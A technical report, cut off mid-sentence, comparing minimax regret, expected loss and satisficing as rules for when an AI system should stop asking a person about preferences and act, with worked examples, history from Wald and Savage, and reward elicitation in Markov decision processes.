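# Minimax regret, expected loss and satisficing as rules for when an AI system should stop asking about preferences and act

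## The choice between asking another question and acting

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that a computer system can choose or act for them. It belongs to decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, and to artificial intelligence. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) lists recommender systems, robotics and the fine-tuning (further training) of large language models among the areas where systems infer what people value from their choices between two options.

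No matter how many questions it asks, an AI system never learns a person's preferences exactly. It eventually has to act on partial knowledge, so it needs a rule for when to stop asking and a rule for how to act. Decision analysis has three well-known approaches that each cover both. Minimax regret limits the largest loss that the system's ignorance could cause, expected loss uses the average loss, and satisficing accepts an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, *Value of Information* (2026) calls the problem of when to stop asking and act the "clarify-or-commit problem".

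### Learning a reward function from comparisons

A reward function, which decision analysts call a utility function, is a numerical score that the system tries to learn and then pursues. Researchers often assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, the measurable aspects of an outcome. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated robot arm carried a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and four features mattered: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person and how upright the cup stayed. If x is the list of an option's feature values and w is the list of weights, the option's value is w·x, the sum of each feature value times its weight. The system can measure x but does not know w.

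Two features are enough to show how this works. Suppose a system must choose one of three plans for a person who values both speed and care, in a proportion w that the system does not know:

value = w × speed + (1 − w) × care, with w somewhere between 0 and 1.

Plan A has speed 10 and care 2, so its value is 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w. Plan B has speed 0 and care 8, so its value is 8 − 8w. Plan C scores 3.5 on both features, so its value is 3.5 for any w. A and B tie at w = 0.375, where both are worth 5. B is better when w is lower, and A is better when it is higher. The better of the two is always worth at least 5, so C is never the best plan.

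The system could simply ask the person for w. But people find it hard to put numbers on weights, which Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, give as a main reason for asking them to compare behaviours instead. A comparison query is a question that shows a person two options and asks which is better. If the person picks x over y and makes no error, then x is worth at least as much as y, and so

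w·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The system knows x and y, so this is a linear constraint on w. In the example, the answer "A" to the question "A or B?" gives 16w − 6 ≥ 0, or w ≥ 0.375, and every smaller w drops out. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the answers so far. Here it started as the whole interval from 0 to 1 and has shrunk to the part from 0.375 up. With more features each answer slices the set along a flat plane, but the principle is the same. (Wilde and colleagues work with costs rather than rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

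The same answer shows why a system rarely needs to know w exactly. Any w above 0.375 makes A the best plan, so asking whether w is nearer to 0.5 or 0.9 could not change the decision. Wilde and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated driving task. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and measured how far each was from the true weights and how much worse its path was than the best one. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in the paths clustered at a few values because many different weights led to nearly the same driving.

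The discussion so far has assumed that the person answers without error. Real people make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently remove the true w from the feasible set. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with error-free answers.

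The usual remedy is a noisy-choice model, which gives the probability of each answer instead of forbidding one of them. The standard one for two options is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person picks x over y, given w) = exp(w·x) / (exp(w·x) + exp(w·y)).

Dividing through by exp(w·x) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x − y))), so only the difference in value matters. Two equally good options give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to 1. At w = 0.4, plan A is worth 5.2 and plan B 4.8, and the model has the person picking A about 60% of the time. At w = 1 the gap is 10 and a wrong answer is almost impossible. (These figures depend on the units in which we measure value, so practical versions multiply the values by a coefficient for the person's reliability. Merker and colleagues use a separate coefficient for each feature, on the grounds that people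 can attend to only so much at once.)

With such a model the system keeps a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a bare set. It begins with a prior, p(w), and after each answer applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

The posterior is the distribution over reward functions after the answers so far. If every w between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely, plan A has a 62.5% chance of being better than B before any question. One answer in favour of A raises that to about 93%. The answer makes values of w below 0.375 less likely but doesn't rule them out, and a run of answers in favour of B could make them more likely again.

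### What a question costs, and what acting early costs

Asking questions takes time and effort, so the system may have reason to act even when another answer could change its choice. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP is a model of sequential choice with incomplete information), Boutilier (2002) assigns every question a penalty for the mental burden on the person, the time the answer takes and the computation involved.

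In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators needed 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to say which of two long chatbot answers was better. The queries behind those answers were deliberately hard, so this figure is nearer the top of the range than the middle. People also get tired. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer on surveys that consist of comparisons, reports some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of comparisons approaches 20 or more, though it also calls the maximum length controversial. If that is right, the fortieth answer is more tiring to give than the fourth and gives the system less information.

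Asking a question can also delay work. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents that share one human supervisor. They assign separate penalties to the interruption when an agent submits a question, the supervisor's time in answering it, and every period in which a task stays unfinished. In this setting, a question can delay other tasks because the supervisor answers one question at a time, so an unnecessary question can hold up one that only a human could answer.

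Acting too early can also lose value. In the example, a system that takes plan B for a person with w = 1 delivers a value of 0 when 10 was available. In longer tasks the damage builds up, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing a piece of information from an AI agent's instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the work. On one benchmark of tool-using tasks, when the missing piece was the goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if the goal arrived 10% of the way in, almost as good as the 0.80 with full instructions from the start. It fell to 0.50 when the goal arrived 30% of the way in and to 0.39 at 70%, no better than the 0.40 for agents that never got the goal. The samples were small (between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of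 missing information) and the models date from late 2025, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to current agents. Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that nearly every action depends on the goal and the agent cannot take back actions it has already committed to. That explanation depends little on which model does the work.

### Which question, when to stop, and what to do then

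An elicitation system has to decide which question to ask next, when to stop asking and what to do afterwards. These decisions are separate, and the system can use a different method for each. Descriptions of such systems tend not to distinguish between them, which makes it easy to credit one method with the success of another.

Much of the research concerns how to choose questions. The popular practice in training language models from human feedback is to show people random pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe this as inefficient when the budget for human judgments is limited. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimated that, in a simulated human–robot system, reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions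 chosen by mutual information (the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function), and 413 with the best method.

A plausible criterion can also pick useless questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) examined a then-popular criterion that selects questions to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible, and proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. In a milder case, a robot using this criterion that knows only that the right speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can answer it because the two options are too similar.

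Bıyık and colleagues prefer mutual information for choosing questions, and their robot stops when no available question would yield enough information to outweigh the penalty for asking it. But information about w does not always improve the decision. Once the person in the example has ruled out every w below 0.375, plan A is best for every remaining w. A question about whether w is nearer to 0.5 or to 0.9 still yields information, though, and a robot with a low enough penalty would ask it. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, tie the stopping rule to the decision by having their system stop when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold.

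Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, note that a system could use probabilities to choose its questions and still make the final decision by minimax regret, which uses none. So an experiment in which a system learns w quickly is evidence for its way of choosing questions, but it doesn't show whether the system stopped at the right time or then took the right action.

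### Regret, expected loss and the three rules

To compare the rules we need a measure of how much a person loses when the system acts on incomplete knowledge. Let V(a, w) be the value of action a when the true weight is w. The regret of a is the value lost, under that w, by taking a instead of the best available action:

regret(a, w) = max over b of V(b, w) − V(a, w).

Nobody has to feel anything for this to apply; regret in this sense is just a shortfall. It does require numbers, though. A bare ranking of the plans could tell the system that it may have missed the best one, but not whether the miss was worth another question. (Wilde and colleagues divide where this definition subtracts, so their regret is a ratio of costs instead of an amount.)

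The true w is unknown, so the system has to summarise regret over all the values that w might take. If F is the feasible set, the max regret of an action is its largest regret anywhere in F:

max regret(a) = max over w in F of regret(a, w).

If the system has a posterior p(w), it can take the average instead, which is the expected loss:

expected loss(a) = ∫ regret(a, w) p(w) dw.

The action with the lowest expected loss also has the highest expected value, because the value of the best action does not depend on which action the system takes. However, the action with the smallest max regret is not always the one with the highest worst-case value.

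For the three plans, the values and regrets at the two extremes of w are as follows.

| Plan | Value at w = 0 | Value at w = 1 | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (speed 10, care 2) | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B (speed 0, care 8) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C (3.5 on both) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The extreme values of w are enough to find each plan's maximum regret before any question, because no plan's regret peaks between them. A's regret falls steadily from 6 to 0 as w rises to 0.375, where A and B tie, and then stays at 0. B's regret is 0 up to the tie and then climbs to 10. C's regret falls from 4.5 to 1.5 at the tie and then rises to 6.5. The table is not enough to find the expected loss, because an average also depends on the values in between and on how likely each w is.

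Under minimax regret, the system asks until some action has max regret at or below a set tolerance, then takes the action with the smallest max regret. Under expected loss, it asks as long as some question's value of information (how much the answer is expected to improve the final decision) is greater than the loss from asking it, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Under satisficing, it stops as soon as it finds an option that meets an aspiration level, a standard of value set beforehand, and takes that option without looking for the best one.

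Somebody has to choose the tolerance for minimax regret and the aspiration level for satisficing. The expected-loss rule needs a prior and a value for the person's time, in the same units as the value of the plans. (The threshold of Chajewska and colleagues removes the need to value the person's time, but somebody has to choose the threshold.) In the example, one error-free answer to "A or B?" would identify the best plan and bring its regret to zero. Whether the question is worth asking, and which plan to take if nobody is there to answer it, depends on the rule.

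## The case for minimax regret: a limit on the worst loss

If nobody can answer a question about the three plans, a system that follows minimax regret takes plan A, whose max regret of 6 is the smallest of the three. Maximin, which selects the action with the highest worst-case value, leads to plan C instead, because C is worth 3.5 for every w, whereas A could be worth only 2 and B could be worth 0. The two rules are easy to confuse because both depend on the worst case and neither uses probabilities, but maximin limits how bad the result can be, while minimax regret limits how much better the system could have done with the same options.

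### Savage's version of Wald's rule

Both rules come from statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea to Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1939 that a statistician with no probabilities for the possible states of the world could choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald also worked on when to stop collecting evidence. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that tests of naval shells used far too many rounds, when an experienced ordnance expert could often see much earlier which firing method was better. Wald devised a procedure in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or observe again. A system that asks about preferences faces much the same decision after each answer.

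In his published work, Wald treated loss as negative income, which makes the rule the same as maximin. Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, thought that version untenable. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), he gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1, using it if it is defective costs 10, and using it if it is sound gains 1. Someone who minimises the largest negative income will replace the ladder however strongly tests suggest that it is sound, because if it is defective, the best possible income is −1 whatever the tests show.

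Savage therefore measured loss against the best act for the actual state of the ladder. This report calls that loss regret, a word Savage avoided because it sounded too emotional. On this measure, throwing away a sound ladder is also a mistake, with a regret of 2, so a test that makes the mistake less likely is useful. The change matters for elicitation because a rule for when to stop asking is of little use if answers can't affect the choice.

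Minimax regret ignores what people know but can't prove, though, and Savage did not endorse it as a general principle. Suppose someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Without probabilities, minimax regret means tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept, yet Savage expected readers in the 1950s to see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment.

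Savage found minimax regret acceptable in a narrower case, where the largest possible regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose. He imagines someone recommending a different act because of a broker's tip. Savage replies that the minimax act can lose at most a small, known amount, and that nobody can give the same assurance about the alternative. He thought even a believer in personal probabilities might answer this way, because people's probabilities are often too vague to act on with confidence.

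Such cases are common, on Savage's account, because observations often take little effort or expense compared with what is at stake. This links minimax regret to asking questions, since an answer is a kind of observation. In the example, a possible loss of 6 is not small when the best plan is worth between 5 and 10. But one error-free answer to "A or B?" reduces the possible loss to zero, so the condition then holds.

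Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". Savage meant that it had failed to provide a nearly universal rule for statistical problems. This leaves open whether the rule suits a problem in which the system can keep asking until the possible loss is small.

### From unknown states to unknown preferences

In these examples the unknown was a fact about the world, such as the condition of a ladder. In 2003 Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, applied the rule to a person's unknown utility function, a use that they thought decision analysts had not considered. Boutilier and colleagues later extended it to products with billions of possible configurations. Their definitions build up minimax regret in stages, starting with two actions. The pairwise regret of taking a instead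 of b is the most by which b could be better:

PR(a, b, F) = max over w in F of [V(b, w) − V(a, w)].

As before, F is the feasible set and V(a, w) is the value of action a under w. It helps to imagine an adversary who sees the system choose a and then gives the person whichever w in F makes that choice look worst against b. The max regret of a is its largest pairwise regret against any available action, and minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any action achieves:

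MR(a, F) = max over b of PR(a, b, F)

MMR(F) = min over a of MR(a, F).

This max regret is the same quantity as in the previous section, since it makes no difference whether we maximise first over w or first over b. Working with pairs makes the calculation easier. When values are weighted sums of features, the difference between two values is linear in w, and so is every constraint that an answer adds. The system can then find each pairwise regret with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. (Sequential problems, where each action is a whole policy, are much harder.)

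For the three plans before any question, the pairwise regrets are as follows.

| Plan taken | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| C | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The system keeps asking until MMR(F) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance, then takes an action a* with the smallest max regret. In the example, if the tolerance is 6 or more, the system takes plan A without asking anything; otherwise it asks.

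When the system stops, no available action is better than a* by more than δ. To prove this, let w₀ be the person's true w, and assume that it is still in F. Then for any available action b,

V(b, w₀) − V(a*, w₀) ≤ PR(a*, b, F) ≤ MR(a*, F) = MMR(F) ≤ δ.

The first step holds because pairwise regret is a maximum over F, and w₀ is in F. The second holds because max regret is a maximum over all actions, including b. The equality holds because the system chose a* to minimize max regret, and the last step is the stopping condition. The proof doesn't depend on how likely any w is, how many questions the system asked or how it chose them. It requires w₀ to be in F, so a single wrong answer can invalidate the guarantee.

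Wang and Boutilier also point out that more information can never raise the minimax regret. Suppose an answer shrinks F to a smaller set F′. Each action's max regret over F′ is a maximum over fewer values of w, so it is no larger than before. Since this holds for every action, the smallest max regret can't rise either, and MMR(F′) ≤ MMR(F). An answer may leave the bound unchanged, but it never weakens a guarantee the system already had.

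The person's actual loss can still go up. Take someone with w = 0.6, for whom A is the best plan. If the system asks nothing, it takes A and the person loses nothing. Suppose it instead asks whether 7 extra points of care would be better than 3 extra points of speed. The person correctly says yes, which rules out every w above 0.7. Over the remaining range, the max regrets are 6 for A, 5.2 for B and 4.5 for C, so the system switches to C. This lowers the bound from 6 to 4.5 but raises the person's actual loss from 0 to 3.3. If the system's tolerance is above 4.5 and it stops there, the person is worse off for having answered.

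Asking "A or B?" would have avoided the problem, since either answer brings the bound to 0 even though it leaves a wide range of possible values for w.

Savage gave a similar example of how a loss can have a low bound even when the truth is unknown. Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. They must jointly bet 1 unit on which side has the majority. If they agree to bet on whichever side wins a random sample of 1,001 ballots, the largest loss that either expects falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008, although no sample would change either man's mind.

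### Why do without probabilities?

A system could put a prior on w and average over it instead of considering the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues accept that this may be entirely appropriate when the probabilities are available, but they argue that often they are not. It is hard to construct a reasonable prior over the utility functions of a wide class of users, and calculations with one generally need approximations. Upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain and update.

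Their other argument is that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out to be far from optimal. They had seen this in procurement, where clients of automated preference elicitation did not want to "leave money on the table" even if the odds of doing so were low. These clients wanted a guaranteed limit on what further questions could have saved them. A max regret of δ provides that limit. It also limits the expected loss, because the average regret of a* can't be greater than its maximum, whatever probabilities someone later assigns to the values in F.

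Minimax regret still depends on assumptions. Someone has to choose the features and the range of possible weights at the start, and the limit on regret doesn't cover a person whose w lies outside that range. The tolerance is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. But the system doesn't need a probability for each w within the range, which is a bigger advantage when it meets a new kind of user than when it has records of thousands of similar people.

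Minimax regret is usually criticized as too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues call this worry "largely unfounded" because a system can usually reduce max regret to a very low level with relatively few questions, which leaves little loss to guard against. This is a good reply as long as the person keeps answering, but it doesn't help a system that has to act while max regret is still high, such as one that must choose among the three plans with nobody to ask.

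### Letting chance decide

So far the system has had to choose one plan outright. Wald and Savage also allowed mixed acts, in which a random device makes the choice. If the system takes A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375, the average value is

0.625 × (2 + 8w) + 0.375 × (8 − 8w) = 4.25 + 2w.

The best plan is worth 8 at w = 0 and 10 at w = 1, so this mixture falls short by 3.75 at both ends and by less in between. Its max regret is 3.75, compared with 6 for plan A alone.

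No other mixture has a lower max regret. To see this, average each plan's regrets at the two ends, giving a weight of 0.625 to w = 0 and 0.375 to w = 1. The results are 3.75 for A, 3.75 for B and 5.25 for C. Every mixture of the plans therefore averages at least 3.75, and a maximum can't be lower than an average. (Statisticians call these weights a least favourable prior, and they connect minimax regret to expected loss.)

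The 3.75 figure is an average over the random draw, but the person receives only one plan. Someone with w = 1 has a 37.5% chance of getting plan B and losing the full 10, more than anyone could lose with plan A. Whether 3.75 is a better guarantee than 6 depends on how many such choices the system makes, since the losses average out only over many. A client who wants a firm limit on the loss from a single important decision would do better with A.

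Chance can also help with the choice of question. In another of Savage's examples, there are three numbered coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player has to guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and loses 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for looking at a coin. Without looking, the lowest expected loss the player can guarantee is 4, by guessing at random. Looking at the first coin raises this to 5, the original 4 plus 1 for looking, because the first coin may itself be the odd one out.

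But if the player picks a coin at random and guesses the opposite of what it shows, the guess is wrong only when that coin is the odd one. This has a one-third chance however the coins are arranged, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, and looking is now worth the fee. The loss in this example includes the fee for looking, while the δ rule leaves the cost of questions for whoever sets the tolerance to consider separately. Wang and Boutilier mention that a system could instead weigh the cost of a question against the predicted improvement.

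### How many questions it takes

The guarantee is useful in practice only if the bound falls before the person loses patience. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the person to compare the action the system would take now with the alternative that gives this action its largest possible regret. In the example, the first question is therefore "A or B?". If the person prefers the system's current choice, that choice can no longer cause any regret relative to the alternative. If the person prefers the alternative, the bound may not fall, though in this example that answer also settles which plan is better.

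Their experiments used bound queries, which ask whether the value of some feature or combination of features is above a given number, and did not test this method for comparisons. One problem was choosing a rental car from about 62 billion configurations. The initial minimax regret was about 18% of the value of the best car. When each question concerned either the car the system would currently choose or the alternative that could beat it by the largest margin, minimax regret fell below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160, averaged over 45 simulated users. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Asking this many questions might be reasonable for an expensive industrial purchase, but few people would answer 80 to rent a car.

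The method with the best theoretical guarantee always halves the widest remaining range of values, so the bound shrinks at a known rate. In the car problem it was much slower in practice because it used questions on combinations of features that no available car had.

Wang and Boutilier compared the bound with the loss simulated users actually suffered. A bidding agent had to choose among 27 combinations of bids for three goods, with values scaled from 0 to 1. With the best method of choosing questions, the average bound fell below 0.1 within 20 questions. The true average regret was already below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20. The bound was therefore much higher than the typical loss. A system that waited for a low bound kept asking after its choice was already good, and for most users the extra questions proved that the choice was good rather than improving it.

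The same experiments show that worst-case reasoning can be a poor way to choose questions. One method chose the question that would reduce the bound most if it received the less helpful answer. It stopped making progress after at most five questions, with an average bound of 0.8 and an average true regret of 0.3, because every remaining question had at least one possible answer that left the bound unchanged. The successful method weighted the two answers by their probabilities, assuming that all values within the current bounds were equally likely. These probabilities affected only the choice of questions, and the final choice still used minimax regret. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

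The evidence for comparison queries is weaker. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, tested questions that compare two settings of a few features while the related features stay fixed. On a car-rental problem, every strategy except the one that used only comparisons reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, averaged over 20 simulated users. Comparisons worked well for the first ten or so questions and then fell behind. Only the strategies that also asked about complete cars, with gambles between the best and worst cars as a yardstick, reduced regret to zero. Comparing whole options ("A or B?") may work better than comparing a few features, but this experiment did not test it.

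All the simulated users in these three studies answered without error. The results therefore show how fast the bound can fall when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for real people.

### When an extra option changes the choice

The main theoretical objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the system doesn't take. Suppose only plans A and C are available. A's max regret is 1.5, at w = 0, and C's is 6.5, at w = 1, so the system takes A. Now add plan D, with speed 0 and care 12, whose value is 12 − 12w. At w = 0, D is worth 12, which raises A's max regret to 10 and C's to 8.5. D has a max regret of 10, at w = 1. The system now takes C, although it rejects D and nothing about A, C or the person has changed.

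(If the system can choose at random, this reversal disappears, because an even mixture of A and D has a max regret of only 5. But mixing does not remove the problem in general, and Savage shows how to construct reversals that survive it.)

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Savage illustrated it with a customer who was going to buy something else but asks for a duck on seeing that the butcher has geese. Savage agreed that it would be absurd to say such a rule selects the best option, but replied that nobody had claimed this and that minimax regret was a rule of thumb for situations in which nobody could say what was best.

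Other researchers studied which principles a rule must give up. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choice without probabilities by the axioms they satisfy, and published a fuller treatment in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate and extend the results. Maximin and minimax regret share six axioms. For example, relabelling the possible states or listing the same state twice makes no difference under either rule. The two rules differ on two further principles.

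The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option never changes the ranking of the options already there. Maximin satisfies it because a plan's worst value does not depend on the other plans. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when the added option is not the unique best under any possible reward function. Plan D fails this condition because it is the best plan for every w below 0.5.

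The other principle, which Puppe and Schlag take from Chernoff, is roughly that whatever all the options have in common should not affect the choice. Minimax regret does better than maximin here. Suppose plans A, B and C all come with the same 6 extra points of care. This adds 6(1 − w) to the value of each plan, so the differences between them, and hence the regrets, do not change. But the worst values become 8 for A, 0 for B and 3.5 for C, and maximin switches from C to A because of points the person would receive under any plan.

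Puppe and Schlag's results imply that no rule can satisfy the six shared axioms and both of these principles in full. Expected loss satisfies both principles but violates one of the six axioms, because it needs a weight for each state. If all states have equal weight, listing one of them twice doubles its influence, and if the weights are unequal, the labels matter. Any rule that has no prior and ignores whatever the options have in common must therefore be menu-dependent.

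Later work connects menu dependence with the lack of a prior more directly. As Puppe and Schlag describe it, Hayashi's 2006 rule minimises the largest expected regret over a set of priors. The rule becomes minimax regret if the set contains every prior, and expected utility if it contains only one. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person does not reduce to a single prior. On this view, a choice that changes with the menu is a sign that the chooser has no settled probabilities, and it need not be a mistake.

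A more positive defence is that the availability of an option can be a good reason to choose differently. Savage imagines a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available and settles on duck. This is a reasonable compromise if some members care a great deal about the goose. The possible values of w are like members of such a committee. When only A and C are on offer, a person who values only care loses 1.5 if the system takes A. Once D is also on offer, that person loses 10 if the system takes A, and taking C instead reduces that loss slightly.

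The analogy is imperfect because a committee has several members to satisfy, while the system serves one person with one w. Someone with w = 0.6 prefers A to C by 3.3 whether or not D exists. Menu dependence also lets whoever draws up the list of options influence the choice by adding an option that the system will not take. In an AI system, the list may come from the part of the program that generates plans.

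How much harm this can do depends on the tolerance. Suppose a system takes a from a short menu and c from a longer menu that includes everything on the short one, c was also on the short menu, and max regret was at most δ both times. The first guarantee means c is better than a by at most δ, and the second means a is better than c by at most δ, so the switch changes the person's value by at most δ in either direction. In the example, the system switched from A to C without asking anything, when the bound for C was 8.5, and the switch could leave the person worse off by as much as 6.5. If it had first asked "A or D?", one error-free answer would have reduced the bound to zero and the system would not have taken C.

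## How minimax regret is computed and tested in sequential problems

Choosing among the three plans is a single decision, but many AI systems make a long series of choices, each of which affects what they can do later. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The system needs a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state.

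Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to problems in which the system knows everything except the rewards. Even small problems have too many policies to compare pair by pair. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are almost 10 million (5¹⁰) ways to assign an action to each state.

### Policies as visit counts

A policy's value is still a weighted sum, which makes the problem manageable. Let f(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

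f(s, a) = Σ over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t).

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less. If γ = 0.95, the counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value:

value = Σ over s, a of r(s, a) f(s, a) = r·f.

This has the same form as w·x, with unknown rewards in place of the weights and visit counts in place of the features. For example, Plan A could be a policy that collects 10 discounted units of speed and 2 of care, where a unit of speed is worth w and a unit of care is worth 1 − w.

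The visit counts also have to fit together. The count for each state must equal the probability of starting there, α(s′), plus the discounted flow into it from other visits:

Σ over a of f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ × Σ over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a).

Any non-negative f that meets these linear constraints belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total count for s. (Regan and Boutilier's matrix version of the constraint has a 1 where the algebra needs 1/γ. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, give the correct version.)

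If every answer adds a linear constraint on r, the feasible set F is a polytope, a region with flat sides. Minimax regret is then

MMR(F) = min over f of max over g and r in F of (r·g − r·f),

where g holds the visit counts of a rival policy. This is the definition from the previous section with policies as the actions. Since a policy may choose its actions at random, it corresponds to the version that allows mixtures, so for the three plans the answer is 3.75 and not 6.

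### Two programs that take turns

For a fixed rival and a fixed reward function, r·g − r·f is linear in f. The trouble is the number of rivals and reward functions. Only the corners of F matter, but if the system knows each of 50 rewards only to within an interval, F has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation, which starts with a short list of pairs (a reward function and a rival policy) and adds to it only when necessary:

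1. A master program finds the policy f with the smallest max regret, m, against the pairs on the list. This is a linear program. Because the adversary can use only those pairs, m is never higher than the true minimax regret.
2. A subproblem takes this f and searches all of F for the reward function and rival that give it the largest regret. The result is f's actual max regret, so it is never lower than the true minimax regret.
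3. If the two values are equal, f is a minimax regret policy and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new pair to the list and goes back to step 1.

In the three-plan example, if the master program starts with plan A and an empty list, the subproblem finds a regret of 6, at w = 0 with B as the rival. Once that pair is on the list, the master program switches to B, which has no regret against it. The subproblem then finds a regret of 10, at w = 1 with A as the rival. With both pairs on the list, the master program's best choice is to mix A and B with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, for a regret of 3.75. The subproblem finds no higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

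Solving the subproblem takes the most time. Both r and g are unknown, and their product makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Regan and Boutilier rewrite the subproblem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pair of state and action has a variable that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 if not. In their tests, computing time grew faster than the number of states, and exact solutions were practical only for small problems.

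The system doesn't always need an exact solution, though. The gap between the two values shrank quickly in the first few rounds, and the subproblem's value bounds the current policy's regret in every round. The system can stop once that value is at or below the tolerance.

A faster alternative is the linear relaxation, which lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. The reward function it finds is still in F, so the current policy has the resulting regret under that reward function, but another reward function may give it higher regret. The relaxation therefore gives only a lower bound on max regret, and constraint generation may no longer converge to the right policy. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10% in the tests, which is probably good enough for choosing questions. It isn't enough for a guarantee, which needs an upper bound. If the tolerance is 5 and the relaxation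 gives 4.8, the true max regret could still be 5.2.

### Why solving one step at a time fails

The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which breaks the problem into single steps and works out the best action for each. This also works for maximin when the transition probabilities are uncertain. It doesn't work for minimax regret with unknown rewards because, as Regan and Boutilier explain, it would let the adversary choose a different reward function at every step, when the person has only one.

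Suppose the system has to do two jobs in a row, can use plan A, B or C for each, and can't ask anything or choose at random. Plan A has the smallest max regret for each job taken alone, so a system that considered the jobs separately would use A twice, with a total max regret of 12. Using A for one job and B for the other lowers the max regret to 10, because the two plans together are worth 10 whatever w is, while the best possible total is 16 at w = 0 and 20 at w = 1. A step-by-step calculation would assume w = 0 for the job done with A and w = 1 for the job done with B, so it would calculate a max regret of 16 for this policy and wrongly reject it.

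### Which reward to ask about

In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, every question is whether a single reward r(s, a) is at least b, the midpoint of the interval in which that reward must lie. Either answer halves the interval. An interviewer can turn such a question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which people may find easier than judging a number. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about.

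The halve-largest-gap rule asks about the reward with the widest interval. The current-solution rule also takes into account how much that reward matters to the decision, and picks the state and action with the highest

max(f(s, a), g(s, a)) × gap(s, a),

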